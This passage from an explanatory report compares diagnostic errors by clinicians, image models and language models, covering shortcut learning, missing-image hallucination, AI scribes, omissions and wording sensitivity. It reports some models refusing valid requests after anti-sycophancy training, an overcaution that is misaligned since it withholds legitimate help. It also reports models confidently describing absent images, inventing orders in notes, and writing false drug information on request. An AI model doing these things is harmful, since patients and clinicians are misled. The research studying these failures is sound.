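Radiologists who know about side markers can see them, but some of the information in an image is invisible to the reviewer. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from a scan. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, including on images from hospitals outside their training data.

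Gichoya and colleagues looked for an ordinary explanation of how the networks predicted race and did not find one. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Breast density and age together reached 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. The information was also spread across the image. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of a chest X-ray as with the whole. They kept their accuracy when the researchers filtered out the broad light and dark areas until the anatomy was no longer recognisable, and they did better than chance on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels.

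Other results are less striking. Gichoya and colleagues cite a study of 1,296 chest X-rays in which the AUC was only 0.66. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasounds at other institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not carry over well. According to the paper, the networks inferred race from other predicted characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

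If race is correlated with the diagnostic label in the training data, perhaps because one group had less access to care, a network that can learn to predict race could use it as a shortcut when diagnosing pneumonia. It does not necessarily do so, but a radiologist reviewing the result would have no way to notice if it did.

### Is an unfamiliar feature a shortcut or a new sign?

Limiting image models to the signs in radiology textbooks would exclude some real evidence. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* gives two examples. Networks have predicted blood pressure, smoking and serious heart problems from photographs of the retina. Others have predicted patients' pain levels from knee X-rays, which offered a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain.

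A feature can be useful even if it lies outside any suspicious region. People can learn to sense that a mammogram is abnormal from its overall look, without relying on a particular lesion. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, a network designed to detect cancer was worse at distinguishing normal images from those with only this overall signal than from those with visible cancers. Here, people may have been using information that the network mostly missed.

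Several tests help to distinguish a real sign from a shortcut, though none is enough alone.

The first step is to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. This shows whether the model relies on the feature, but not whether the feature is medically relevant. We already know that a side marker has no effect on the lungs, so a model that relies on one is using the wrong evidence. If a model relies on a faint texture in breast tissue, we still need to find out whether that texture is related to disease.

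Researchers can then test the suspected source of a feature by holding it constant. If a texture comes from a particular scanner, it should stop predicting cancer among patients who were all scanned on that machine. Zech and colleagues did something similar when they balanced their data so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. Developers can also check the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as the sharpness of the image. If one of these networks can separate patients with COVID-19 from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in one public dataset, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

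Testing at other hospitals is useful, but it can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as those used in training. If sicker patients everywhere have their X-rays taken from the front, a model that uses the direction of the beam will pass the test.

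Makino and colleagues note that the signs radiologists use have a physiological basis. A new feature would be much more credible if researchers could find its cause in the tissue, or if it appeared in healthy people who later developed the disease. Such research takes years and requires people who understand both the disease and the data. *The doctor's blind spot*, a newsletter article, describes a 2026 study led by Courtney Lyles of the University of California, Davis, in which clinicians, engineers and social scientists examined a model's features together. The article reports that the group found shortcuts, but doesn't give figures for how often the group was right.

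### Vision-language models without the image

All these studies tested networks built for images. LLMs that accept images, known as vision-language models, can also use the accompanying text to reach an answer. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested, without the image, models released in 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

Asadi and colleagues asked AI models 200 questions that referred to an image, such as what type of fracture was visible on a chest X-ray, without attaching one. The right response is to point out that the image is missing, but on average the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers often add, most models did so in 90–100% of cases. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It reported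 diseases more often than normal findings, and the common ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a false diagnosis of cancer.

The researchers then ran standard tests of image understanding with the images removed. Four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. That figure needs some care, because blind guessing also scores points, 50% on a yes-or-no question and 20% on one with five options. The results for one medical test with five options per question show how much the images added:

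| Model | Correct without images | Correct with images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 78% |

All three models did far better than chance without the images. Gemini 3 Pro's score roughly doubled when it had them, rising by 40 percentage points, so it was clearly using them. That gain does not fit the paper's claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the improvement from adding them.

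Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on most types of question. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model responding as if there were an image uses patterns in the test that it does not use when openly guessing, but they haven't identified the mechanism.

To test how well a model could score using such patterns alone, the researchers trained a small text-only LLM on questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it beat the vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average, although it had never received an X-ray. A published claim that a model outperforms radiologists on such a test may therefore be weak evidence that it can read X-rays.

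Asadi and colleagues tried to repair three tests by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions. On the remaining questions of the medical test in the table, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 78% to 52% and GPT-5.1 from 66% to 41%. The method probably exaggerates the problem. If three models each guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, and the researchers would discard those. The remaining questions also include many whose wording suggests a wrong answer. On a microscopy test, GPT-5.1 scored 15% after the cleaning, which is worse than guessing. The researchers use the cleaned scores to compare these models with one another, not to measure absolute ability.

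Vision-language models have a weakness similar to that of the older COVID-19 networks, because they can rely on the wording of a question as those networks relied on the side marker. These tests don't show whether a vision-language model that does use an X-ray responds to the same parts of it as a radiologist. A clinician also can't tell from a fluent description whether the model used the image, because Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real images and of missing ones.

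Software can compare a model's answers to each question with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers that may not depend on the image, but notes that the label is only a proxy for whether the model used it, which nobody can observe directly. A model might reach the same correct answer from the text alone or from the image. Asadi and colleagues report that in a companion study of heart images, a system that included this kind of check stopped describing missing images, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

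## What mistakes do clinicians make?

A clinician who reviews an AI system's output can also be wrong. Researchers have studied clinicians' errors for decades, and the same kinds occur in many specialties. A colleague would probably notice some of these errors, but may miss those that come from habits or working conditions they share.

### Settling on a diagnosis too early

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis and ending the search before the evidence justifies it. Illness scripts make this error easy, since a doctor may take the rest of a familiar story for granted. A doctor who sees the pale patch on the breathless woman's X-ray might decide on pneumonia and never ask about her ankles. Anchoring is a related error in which a doctor still gives a first impression too much weight after contrary evidence arrives.

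*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found a diagnostic error in 52 of 347 patients (15%), and 43 of the 52 were harmed. One patient arrived after two weeks of worsening mental decline. A brain scan two weeks earlier, after a fall, had suggested possible vascular dementia. The emergency team decided not to repeat the scan, apparently because they already had an explanation and did not look for another.

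Diseases that resemble milder ones are especially easy to miss. Newman-Toker (2025), in *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, reports that emergency departments misdiagnose stroke about 14 times as often when it causes dizziness as when it causes weakness. Dizziness usually has a harmless cause, so a doctor can easily settle on one. The figure does not show how many of these doctors dismissed stroke too soon and how many never considered it.

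### Missing what is in the image

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that a radiologist who has found one abnormality is less likely to notice a second. Researchers call this satisfaction of search. It matters most for findings that nobody asked about. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* gives the example of a lung nodule, which is the target when a doctor orders a scan to look for cancer but an incidental finding when the doctor suspects pneumonia.

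People can also look straight at something and not notice it because their attention is on another task, which is called inattentional blindness. *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (Drew, Vo and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts are immune to it. According to the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 24 experienced radiologists searched five chest CT scans for lung nodules, which appear as small bright spots. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a dark picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

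The gorilla experiment shows that experts can look directly at an object and still miss it when they are searching for something else. It doesn't measure how often radiologists miss real disease, because a gorilla isn't something they would see in a patient and they are trained to spot incidental findings. Similar experiments have used clinically relevant objects, including a large breast mass.

### Missing rare targets

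Screening is also difficult because almost every image is normal. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In a laboratory experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, volunteers missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in half the trials, 16% when one appeared in a tenth, and 30% when one appeared in a hundredth.

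Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for this low-prevalence effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported noticing anything unusual about an inserted case. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study.

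| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in cancers missed was statistically significant, but the difference in false positives was not. Evans and colleagues think that people who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. Demanding stronger evidence is similar to raising the threshold on an image model. An earlier laboratory study fits this explanation, since it found that rarity did not change radiologists' AUC.

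The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways besides the number of cancers, though one would expect radiologists to try harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. The 30% is also not an ordinary miss rate, because some of the 50 cancers came from older mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal, and the lesion became apparent only on a second look.

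### Fatigue and disagreement

Tired people find it harder to concentrate and to keep several possibilities in mind. *Transforming Clinical Reasoning* (Greengrass, 2025), a narrative review, lists fatigue and overload among the main limits on diagnostic accuracy, especially under pressure. Both make the other errors more likely. For example, a doctor at the end of a night shift is more likely to accept the first plausible diagnosis.

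Even without obvious fatigue, clinicians sometimes judge the same case differently the second time. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists judged twice whether each of 65 lung CT scans was normal. The most consistent radiologist changed the verdict on 11 scans, and the least consistent on 21. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, are also inconsistent. In an earlier study cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists re-examined breast samples they had diagnosed months before. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, but for only 53% of samples with abnormal cells that were not cancer.

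Some readers are consistently stricter than others. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists graded 425 slides of an early, contained form of breast cancer, and some tended to give lower grades throughout while others gave higher ones. Readers can also see the same thing but measure or classify it differently. In *Application of computer‐aided detection for NCCN‐based follow‐up recommendation in subsolid nodules*, five readers, three of them residents, assessed 60 cases of lung nodules without computer help. Pairs of readers recommended different follow-up in 39% of comparisons. In about three-quarters of those, both readers had chosen the same nodule as the most worrying, but they usually disagreed about its size or type.

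### Which errors does a colleague catch?

Two readers together miss more than they would if they made their errors independently. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, a systematic review, includes a Dutch test from 2001 on 100 chest X-rays, in which single readers found 33% of lung cancers. If a cancer counts as found when either of two readers flags it, pairs with independent errors would miss 0.67 × 0.67 = 45% of cancers and find 55%. The pairs in the test found 46%.

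The Dutch breast screening programme described earlier shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. Its first readers found 616 of 866 cancers, or 71%, and missed 250. Second readers of equal skill whose errors were independent would have found about 178 of those 250, but the actual second readers found 82. Part of the gap is because some of these cancers were invisible or had not yet developed at screening. The rest suggests that a cancer one reader overlooks is often hard for the next reader to find too.

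Colleagues are best at catching slips, when a clinician misses something they would usually notice. The radiologists who changed their minds about the same lung scan were making slips at least some of the time, and a second reader is unlikely to slip on the same scan. A rested colleague can also catch what a tired one missed, as an attending may do in the morning for a resident who has worked all night. Two residents on the same night shift are less able to help each other in this way, because both may be tired.

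Specialists catch errors caused by a lack of specialized knowledge. Reviews cited in *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* found an average disagreement rate of 7.7% between first and second readings, with 2.4% serious enough to affect treatment. The rate is higher for some diseases, such as multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. When specialists re-read 70 CT scans for *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, they fully agreed with the original report in only 46 cases.

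Whether a colleague catches premature closure depends on what they hear first. A colleague who examines the breathless woman from scratch may well ask about her ankles, but one who is told she is "a 70-year-old with pneumonia" starts from the conclusion, and nothing in that summary shows that the question was never asked. *Framing diagnostic error* warns that agreement among several clinicians can hide an error until a complaint or a later review reveals it.

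Reading images together also showed little benefit in two studies. In the chest X-ray test, two radiologists who read side by side found 37% of the cancers, barely more than one alone and fewer than two working separately. In another study from the same review, joint reading of bowel X-rays left sensitivity at 76% and lowered specificity from 91% to 86%, compared with single reading.

Inattentional blindness and the low-prevalence effect are harder for a colleague to correct, because both come from the task. If you picked two of the 24 radiologists in the gorilla experiment at random, there would be a 69% chance that neither had reported the gorilla. In the mammography experiment, the clinic had missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The cancers were therefore visible, but half the cases in the laboratory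 set were cancers. A second reader in the clinic sees as few cancers as the first, and might have missed them too. Changing the task could help more than adding a reader. For example, Evans and colleagues mention laboratory work in which first showing people a burst of images with many targets changed how they searched for rare ones.

### How much harm do these errors cause?

The best-known recent estimate comes from Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. They calculated that about 795,000 Americans a year die or suffer permanent disability after a doctor misses or delays the diagnosis of a dangerous disease, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. About 371,000 of them die. For each disease they multiplied three numbers:

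serious harms = cases × share misdiagnosed × share of those misdiagnosed who are seriously harmed

Stroke has 952,000 cases a year and a diagnostic error rate of 17.5%, so about 166,000 diagnoses are missed or delayed. Slightly over half of these, or 94,000, lead to serious harm. The researchers added up the serious harms from vascular diseases, infections and cancers and got 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious harms to these three groups, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to estimate the total for all diseases.

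The third number is the weakest. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023) points out that it starts from a single average, 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors in five studies. The researchers then adjusted that average for how dangerous each disease is. Two of the five studies asked doctors to recall an error, and people tend to remember the ones that ended badly. Two others reviewed records chosen for signs of trouble. The fifth relied on voluntary reports and probably understated harm. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also object to counting secondary diagnoses, conditions a patient had besides the main reason for the hospital stay. Leaving these out lowers the total to 549,000, which they consider closer to the truth. They would also prefer to say that errors "contributed to" these harms, since some of the patients would have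 died anyway.

Newman-Toker has since argued that the true figure may be higher, and raised his own estimate to about 909,000 to reflect more recent numbers of medical visits. His argument relies partly on a study of a Boston hospital by Dalal and colleagues, in which doctors reviewed 675 admissions and estimated that 7.2% of all general medical inpatients suffered a harmful diagnostic error and that 1.1% were severely harmed. If the rate of severe harm were the same for every hospital admission in the country, it would affect 376,000 people a year, 2.8 times what his team's earlier work implied for hospitals. He concedes that general medical patients may be harder to diagnose than, say, people admitted for planned surgery.

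The doctors who reviewed the Boston records often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement before discussion, measured by kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Records also omit a lot. At two hospitals, researchers who followed emergency patients over time, partly by telephone, found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as a review of selected records did. Most such studies also leave out false positives, so they provide little information about people treated for diseases they did not have.

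All sides of this dispute accept that the harm is large. Error rates for single diseases are more useful than the national total for judging a machine. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that doctors miss or diagnose late 1.5% of heart attacks and 62% of spinal abscesses, which are rare infections near the spinal cord. A machine that missed 10% of cases would be dangerous for heart attacks, but it would be a great improvement for spinal abscesses if it did not produce too many false positives.

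### Which of these errors does a machine avoid?

An image model does not get tired, and while its weights stay fixed, it gives the same image the same score every time, so it would not judge 11 of 65 scans differently on a second reading. It also runs its whole calculation on every image, so it does not stop after the first finding, and a long run of normal mammograms does not shift its threshold. These advantages follow from how such models work, but the repeated score can still be wrong. An LLM has fewer of these advantages, since its answers to the same note can vary.

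Image models can also miss unexpected findings. A model trained only to find lung nodules has no output for anything else, so it could not report the gorilla, whereas four of the 24 radiologists did.

Rattan (2025), in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, an opinion piece for a doctors' and dentists' defence organisation, warns that treating human review as the ultimate safeguard overestimates human reliability, though he still regards clinicians as essential for now. A fair comparison between clinicians and AI has to use clinicians' error rates in ordinary work. The radiologists in the mammography experiment missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory but 30% in the clinic, so a machine should be compared with the 30% rate. The comparison also needs a better standard of truth than one clinician's opinion, such as a biopsy or several years of follow-up, because a pathologist who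 disagrees with a machine about a borderline sample might agree with it six months later. Where two radiologists already read every mammogram, a machine meant to replace them has to perform as well as the pair.

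## What mistakes do language models make on clinical tasks?

An LLM can go wrong in more ways than an image model because it produces text rather than a score. It can record a test that nobody ordered, leave out one that the patient needs, or change its advice because a message contains a typo. Many of the best-known measurements of these errors come from 2024 and 2025 and cover models that developers have since replaced. Tests from 2026 give some idea of which errors remain.

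### Invented facts

LLMs sometimes produce false statements that fit the context, called hallucinations by researchers. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, attributes them to training that rewards likely text rather than verified facts. For example, if notes about tired patients usually include a blood test, the model may give a high probability to a sentence that records an order for one, even when the doctor didn't order it.

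Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note for the patient's file. In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general reported on tests of 20 scribes that the province had approved for doctors to buy. According to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health. CP24 (2026), a Canadian news outlet, reports that some drafts referred the patient for therapy or ordered blood tests, although nobody in the simulated recordings had mentioned either. Van Oyen (2026) reports in *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* that 12 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

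Some of the wrong drug names may come from speech recognition errors rather than the LLM, since a scribe typically converts speech to text before an LLM writes the note. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, told reporters she had asked her own doctor to check an AI scribe's transcript because her voice was not quite normal (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026).

The audit shows that these errors affect many products, but two short tests per product are too few to estimate how many notes contain one. It also scored drafts that no doctor had corrected. AHRQ cites earlier evaluations that found errors in 70% of scribes' notes and invented content in 6% of drafted replies to patients. Those evaluations used different systems and definitions, so we can't tell from comparing them with the audit whether scribes have improved. The ministry may have contributed to the problem by giving the accuracy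 of notes relatively little weight when it assessed vendors.

### Omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a test that measures omissions and harmful recommendations, described in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), and expanded it in 2026. They started with questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and changed the details to protect patients. For each of 100 cases, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. For a simple urinary infection, a good answer includes a urine test, a suitable antibiotic and advice on when to come back, but not an opioid. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating.

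The main results cover 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical articles and guidelines before answering. The systems made a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Even the worst system did better than one that recommended nothing, which would have made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

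The best results have improved since the first version of the test, when PPC Land, a trade news site, reported 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, then the best single model, and 14.5 for GPT-5. But Wu and colleagues changed the scoring as well as the models, so part of the improvement may come from the new scoring.

Some of the omissions are less alarming than they sound, because the grading software often marks an action as missing if the answer only implies it, and many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up. When the researchers asked general-purpose LLMs for complete recommendations, the models' scores rose. This suggests that the models could often have given the missing advice if asked.

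How a study defines an omission can change its results considerably. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* tested ten LLMs on difficult cancer decisions. Their answers fully matched the reference 56.4% of the time when only the requested decisions counted, and 45.5% when missing details also counted against them. The prompt had not explicitly asked for most of those details, and it had limited the explanation to 50 words.

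A second test with a different scoring method, *IatroBench* (2026), also found more harm from omissions than from bad recommendations. It scored six models separately on each. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for bad recommendations, and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. A version of Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, 0.79, but Claude Opus also did the scoring, which may have favoured it.

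LLMs do make errors of commission. Wu and colleagues give the example of a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to prevent a reaction. The newer GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist.

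One omission is particularly dangerous, which is failing to send a patient for urgent investigation. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tested 20 LLMs for it. Cortico is a Canadian clinical software company, and Van Oyen is its chief executive. Each model received summaries of 900 computer-generated patients, 640 with signs of a dangerous condition and 260 without. It listed possible diagnoses and could flag one as concerning. The results for six of the models show the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms:

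| Model | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

GPT-5.2 led an earlier version of Cortico's ranking. On Cortico's test, the best newer models flag far fewer harmless cases than GPT-5.2 but miss about the same share of serious ones.

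The percentages would probably be worse in a clinic. The patients were synthetic, the summaries contained no examination findings or test results, and Cortico excluded cases without a clear right answer, which tended to be harder. Three of the four top-ranked models helped write or check the scoring rules. No doctors took the test, so we can't tell whether doctors would have missed fewer cases.

### Answers that change with irrelevant wording

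Typos and blank spaces enter an LLM's calculation along with the rest of a message, so they can affect its answer.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect medical advice. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language more hesitant or more dramatic, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the whole message in capitals or lower case. Some messages concerned cancer patients, and others came from a health forum on Reddit. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, answered the messages.

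Each of the nine changes shifted the advice on whether patients could manage the problem themselves, typically by 7–9% when averaged over the four models. Dramatic language shifted it by 12.9%, and extra spaces by 6.4%. In some cases the changed message led a model to recommend less care than the patient needed. With extra spaces added, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

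The result for extra spaces is more convincing than the result for dramatic language. Gourabathina and colleagues used an LLM to rewrite messages in a dramatic style, which could have accidentally changed their medical meaning. They added the spaces with a simple program, which left the medical meaning intact. The paper cites research linking a patient's tone to differences in care, so wording can affect doctors too, but a doctor is unlikely to change a treatment because of a double space.

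This weakness persists in recent models. In Wu and colleagues' test, specialists chose ten variations of each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that didn't change the right recommendations. Every model did worse with these variants included, although the clinical tools declined less than the general-purpose LLMs. Some of the drop may be random variation, because the researchers looked at each model's worst result across a growing number of variants, and the worst of eleven attempts is usually below the average.

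### Agreeing with a false premise

A patient who doesn't know that acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug might ask an LLM why one is safer than the other. A helpful reply would correct the mistake. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five LLMs with requests like this, using 50 pairs of brand and generic names. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

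GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests to write false information, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B did best, but it rejected only 21. Chen and colleagues call this sycophancy and attribute it to training that rewards helpfulness. When people rate answers, they may prefer one that does what they asked.

The problem was comparatively easy to reduce because the models already had the relevant knowledge. When the prompt permitted refusal and reminded the model to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Further training was more practical, since a user who knew which fact to mention in the prompt would hardly need the reminder. After training on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100 false requests about cancer drugs that were not in its training examples, up from 12. But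 it also became more likely to refuse valid requests, complying with only 15 of 20.

### Relying on familiar question patterns

LLMs score nearly perfectly on some medical exams, but they could earn part of that score by recognising answers that resemble those in their training text. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. A model that can work out why the other options are wrong should still answer correctly.

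All six models answered fewer questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each got 18 to 25 fewer right.

Bedi and colleagues see this as a sign of pattern matching, but the altered questions may simply be harder, because ruling out all the other options takes more knowledge than recognising one good one. No doctors answered the altered questions for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were both trained to produce long intermediate reasoning, lost the least accuracy. Many newer models are trained in the same way, so these results from early 2025 probably overstate the problem in them.

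Cortico checked indirectly for patterns in its own test by using a simple statistical method whose only medical knowledge was the dataset's figures on which symptoms go with which diseases. This method scored below 18 of the 20 LLMs, so the leading models cannot have relied on those figures alone. However, the method had beaten every model tested on an earlier set of 150 cases.

### Failing to revise a judgement

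Most of these tests give the model all the facts at once, so they can't detect a model that makes a reasonable first guess and then fails to revise it when new facts count against it. Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to examine how well students revise their judgments. For example, a student who thinks the breathless woman probably has pneumonia learns that her blood test for heart failure is high. The student then states whether pneumonia is now much less likely, less likely, just as likely, more likely or much more likely.

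Experts answer the same question, and students earn credit based on how many experts gave the same answer. If six of ten experts choose "less likely", three choose "much less likely" and one chooses "unchanged", the first answer earns 1 point, the second 3/6 = 0.5, and the third 1/6 = 0.17. The test therefore rewards judging the size of a change correctly, as well as its direction. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* adapted 750 such questions for LLMs. Some of these questions ask about the effect on a treatment decision instead of a diagnosis, as PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* explains.

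Agreement with experts is a reasonable way to score a model when no single answer is right, but it lowers the score of a model that weighs the evidence better than the experts do.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, found that LLMs were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the data but struggled at the open-ended start of a case. Most of the models became more accurate when given laboratory results and images. This improvement doesn't show that they abandon a wrong diagnosis when they should, because the correct one may be easier to find with more data.

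Cortico tested something closer to anchoring. It gave seven models the same 900 patients again, with an added line stating that the clinician's working diagnosis was a particular harmless condition. A model that deferred to the clinician would miss more of the patients with signs of a dangerous condition. None of the models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, showed a statistically significant change. One older open model, gpt-oss-120b, did noticeably worse, but the difference was no longer significant after Cortico corrected for making seven comparisons.

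Encouragingly, this suggests that several models from 2026 do not simply adopt a doctor's mistaken impression. But it does not show that the sycophancy Chen and colleagues found has gone, because mentioning a wrong diagnosis puts less pressure on a model than asking it to write something false. The test was also too small to rule out a moderate effect in some models, and a firmer claim, such as saying that a specialist had confirmed the diagnosis, might have influenced them more.

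### Does success on hard cases predict success on easy ones?

Doctors who handle hard cases well can't always manage easier ones, and this inference is even less reliable for LLMs. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* contrasts LLMs' high scores on specialist exams with their striking failures on seemingly trivial reasoning tasks.

GPT-6 Astra's results on Cortico's test show how uneven a model's ability can be. The model missed only 14 of the 640 serious cases, and none of them was a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung or a life-threatening allergic reaction. But 11 of the 14 were pancreatic cancers, and the test included only 25 patients with that disease. All 25 reported recognised warning signs: weight loss, loss of appetite, or pale stools with dark urine. GPT-6.1 Sol, a related model, also missed 11 of the 25. A doctor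 who had watched either model handle hundreds of emergencies correctly would have had no reason to expect it to miss so many pancreatic cancers.

These results come from small numbers of synthetic patients. Doctors are uneven too, and miss far more spinal abscesses than heart attacks, but decades of research and shared experience have taught them where their colleagues tend to fail. LLMs' weak spots differ from one model to another. Most of the models Cortico tested did worst on sudden racing heartbeats, cluster headaches and an inflammatory disease called sarcoidosis, not on pancreatic cancer. A clinician who has learned one model's weaknesses may have to learn a new set when the hospital changes models.

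A model's general ability and price are also poor guides to whether its advice is safe. According to PPC Land, the first version of Wu and colleagues' study found that larger models and those that reasoned better showed more restraint, but did not give reliably safer or more complete advice. Van Oyen reports that answering all 900 of Cortico's cases cost $0.46 with GPT-6 Luna and $21.97 with GPT-6 Astra, and that each model missed 14 serious cases.

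### Why are omissions and fluent inventions hard to notice?

A crude mistake conflicts with something the reviewer already knows. If a dose in a draft is a hundred times the normal one, a doctor can spot the error from that line alone.

An omission leaves no line in the text for a reviewer to check. Suppose an LLM drafts a plan for the breathless woman with a suitable antibiotic, treatment for her asthma and a repeat X-ray in six weeks. Each item is reasonable, but the plan includes no test for heart failure. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to work out independently what the plan should contain and compare the two, which takes nearly as much effort as writing it. A busy reviewer may easily check only what is there. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks identical to a complete one.

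Invented details are also hard to notice because an LLM generates likely text, so its inventions tend to be things that often appear in clinical notes. A blood test for a tired patient looks right whether or not anyone ordered it. A reviewer can't catch the error from medical knowledge alone and has to remember the consultation or go back to the recording. The doctor who saw the patient can do this on the same day, but a colleague who reads the note a month later probably can't.

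Supervisors treat a trainee's poorly presented case as a warning sign. LLM errors often lack this sign because the prose usually stays clear and well organised even when the content is wrong. AHRQ warns that an LLM's confident tone makes errors difficult to detect without careful review.

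## Do clinicians and machines go wrong on the same cases?

On Cortico's test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each missed 11 of the 25 pancreatic cancers. Those totals don't show whether they missed the same patients. If they did, running the second model after the first would have found no more cancers, but if they missed 22 different patients, the second model would have caught every cancer the first one missed. Likewise, when a clinician and a machine judge the same cases, the second judge helps only where the first is wrong and the second is right, so it matters which cases each gets wrong as well as how many.

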